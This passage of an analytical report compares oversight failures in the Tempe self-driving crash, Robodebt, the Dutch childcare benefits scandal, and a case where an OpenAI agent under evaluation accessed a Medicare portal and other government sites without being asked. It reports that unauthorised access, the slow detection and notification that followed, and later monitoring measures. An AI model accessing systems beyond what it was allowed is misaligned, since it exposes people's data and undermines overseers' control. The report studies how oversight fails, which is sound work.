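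Emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament show that the agency's security staff saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, rated the impact as low, and took the portal offline that evening. The minister's advisers heard about it on 17 September. The Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of it on 19 September, nine days after the email.

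| Stage, in Australian time | Length |
|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's record of it (19 June to 12 August) | 54 days |
| From OpenAI's record to its email (12 August to 10 September) | 29 days |
| From the email to the portal's shutdown (10 to 15 September) | 5 days |

The slow inbox and the weekend delay account for only a small part of the 88 days. Most of the time passed before OpenAI had identified the incident. The agency could have closed the portal at any time, but it did not know it needed to. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not sent the email.

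Kwon said the company took a month to give notice after discovering the incident because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and because its staff saw the incident as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts. He now says it is better to inform people even when the information is partial. The agency's own "low" rating may have fairly described the files involved, but it did not reflect that an AI agent had obtained them without anyone asking it to, which was the main reason ministers wanted to know.

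The parliamentary committee on AI was still holding hearings in October 2026 and had not yet determined the causes, so the explanations so far come from OpenAI and government documents. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company told the committee it now monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm for unauthorised internet use. When another incident affected New South Wales, OpenAI notified the state government within 48 hours, much faster than the earlier 83 days, though this is only one case and the company's own account of it.

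Live monitoring by someone with the authority to stop the agent would probably have interrupted this sequence, if that person had recognised the access for what it was. Literacy training for the agency's staff would have saved at most a few days. A register of systems on the market would not have included an unreleased model under evaluation, and even an entry would not have shown what the agent did on a particular night in June.

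Australia is considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. A 15-day limit, like the EU's general limit for serious incidents, would have brought the notice forward by two weeks if counted from 12 August. It would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, because the incident had not yet been found.

### Comparing the four cases

| Case | What people close to it knew | What they could change | Where they could take a warning | When evidence reached someone able to stop the system |
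|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | The operator knew the system's limits but was not watching the road | She could brake or steer at any time | To supervisors, though nobody else was in the car to report her | Recordings of phone use existed, but supervisors seldom watched them |
| Robodebt | Lawyers and staff had doubts from 2014 | Individual debts at most | To managers, the tribunal and the Ombudsman | Senior officials had the legal advice from the start, but averaging continued until November 2019 |
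| Dutch childcare benefits | A lawyer and the Ombudsman identified the injustice in 2017 | Little, while the courts upheld full repayment | To managers, the Ombudsman and the courts | In 2017, but the all-or-nothing rule survived until late 2019 |
| Medicare portal | Nobody knew at first | OpenAI could stop the agent, and the agency could close the portal | To a public inbox, and from there up through the agency | In August at OpenAI and in September at the agency |

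In Tempe and on the Medicare portal, the people who could have stopped the system did not see what it was doing, so faster detection would have helped. In the two benefits schemes, lawyers, employees, ombudsmen and the people with the debts had all noticed that something was wrong, but managers ignored the warnings or explained them away. Another warning would have added little. The schemes had no one who was required to answer a warning and could suspend the demands for money in the meantime.

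Kroll and colleagues argue that before disasters such as the *Challenger* explosion, people in the organisation usually knew of the danger, but social, political or economic pressures kept others from acting on it. The benefits scandals fit this description closely. The Tempe crash fits it in part, since Uber knew that pedestrians crossed away from crosswalks and that operators used their phones. The evidence on the Medicare portal doesn't yet show whether anyone at OpenAI had foreseen that an agent might do this.

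None of the three completed investigations puts the main blame on a lack of AI knowledge among overseers, and the Tempe investigation explicitly rules it out. This is some evidence against relying on literacy courses to prevent the worst failures, but it is weak evidence about ordinary errors, which seldom lead to an inquiry.

The external safeguards also shared a weakness. Each was independent on paper but depended on information from the organisation it was supposed to check. The Australian Ombudsman relied on officials' account of the legal advice, Dutch courts relied on files that the benefits office had compiled, and the Australian agency learned of the access only because the company told it.

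Hindsight makes all these failures look easier to prevent than they were. An investigator who knows about the crash will pick out the 18 phone violations, whereas a supervisor in 2017 saw them among many other problems. The Dutch lawyer's memo now seems decisive, but large organisations produce many critical memos, some of them wrong.

Inquiries also can't show how often oversight succeeds, because they begin with a failure. Suppose 100 offices ignore a serious warning and five of them later cause a scandal. Investigators would find an ignored warning in all five cases, but nobody would investigate the other 95 offices, so the inquiries could not show how much more dangerous it is to ignore a warning than to act on it. They would also miss any office where a caseworker raised the alarm and a manager stopped the tool.

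The Tempe report gives an idea of how much is missing. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times before the crash. The report lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents across the company's test sites, but the list would not include events where an operator braked in time and nothing happened. To estimate how often the operators prevented a crash, someone would have to collect records of every time they took over and simulate what the car would have done otherwise.
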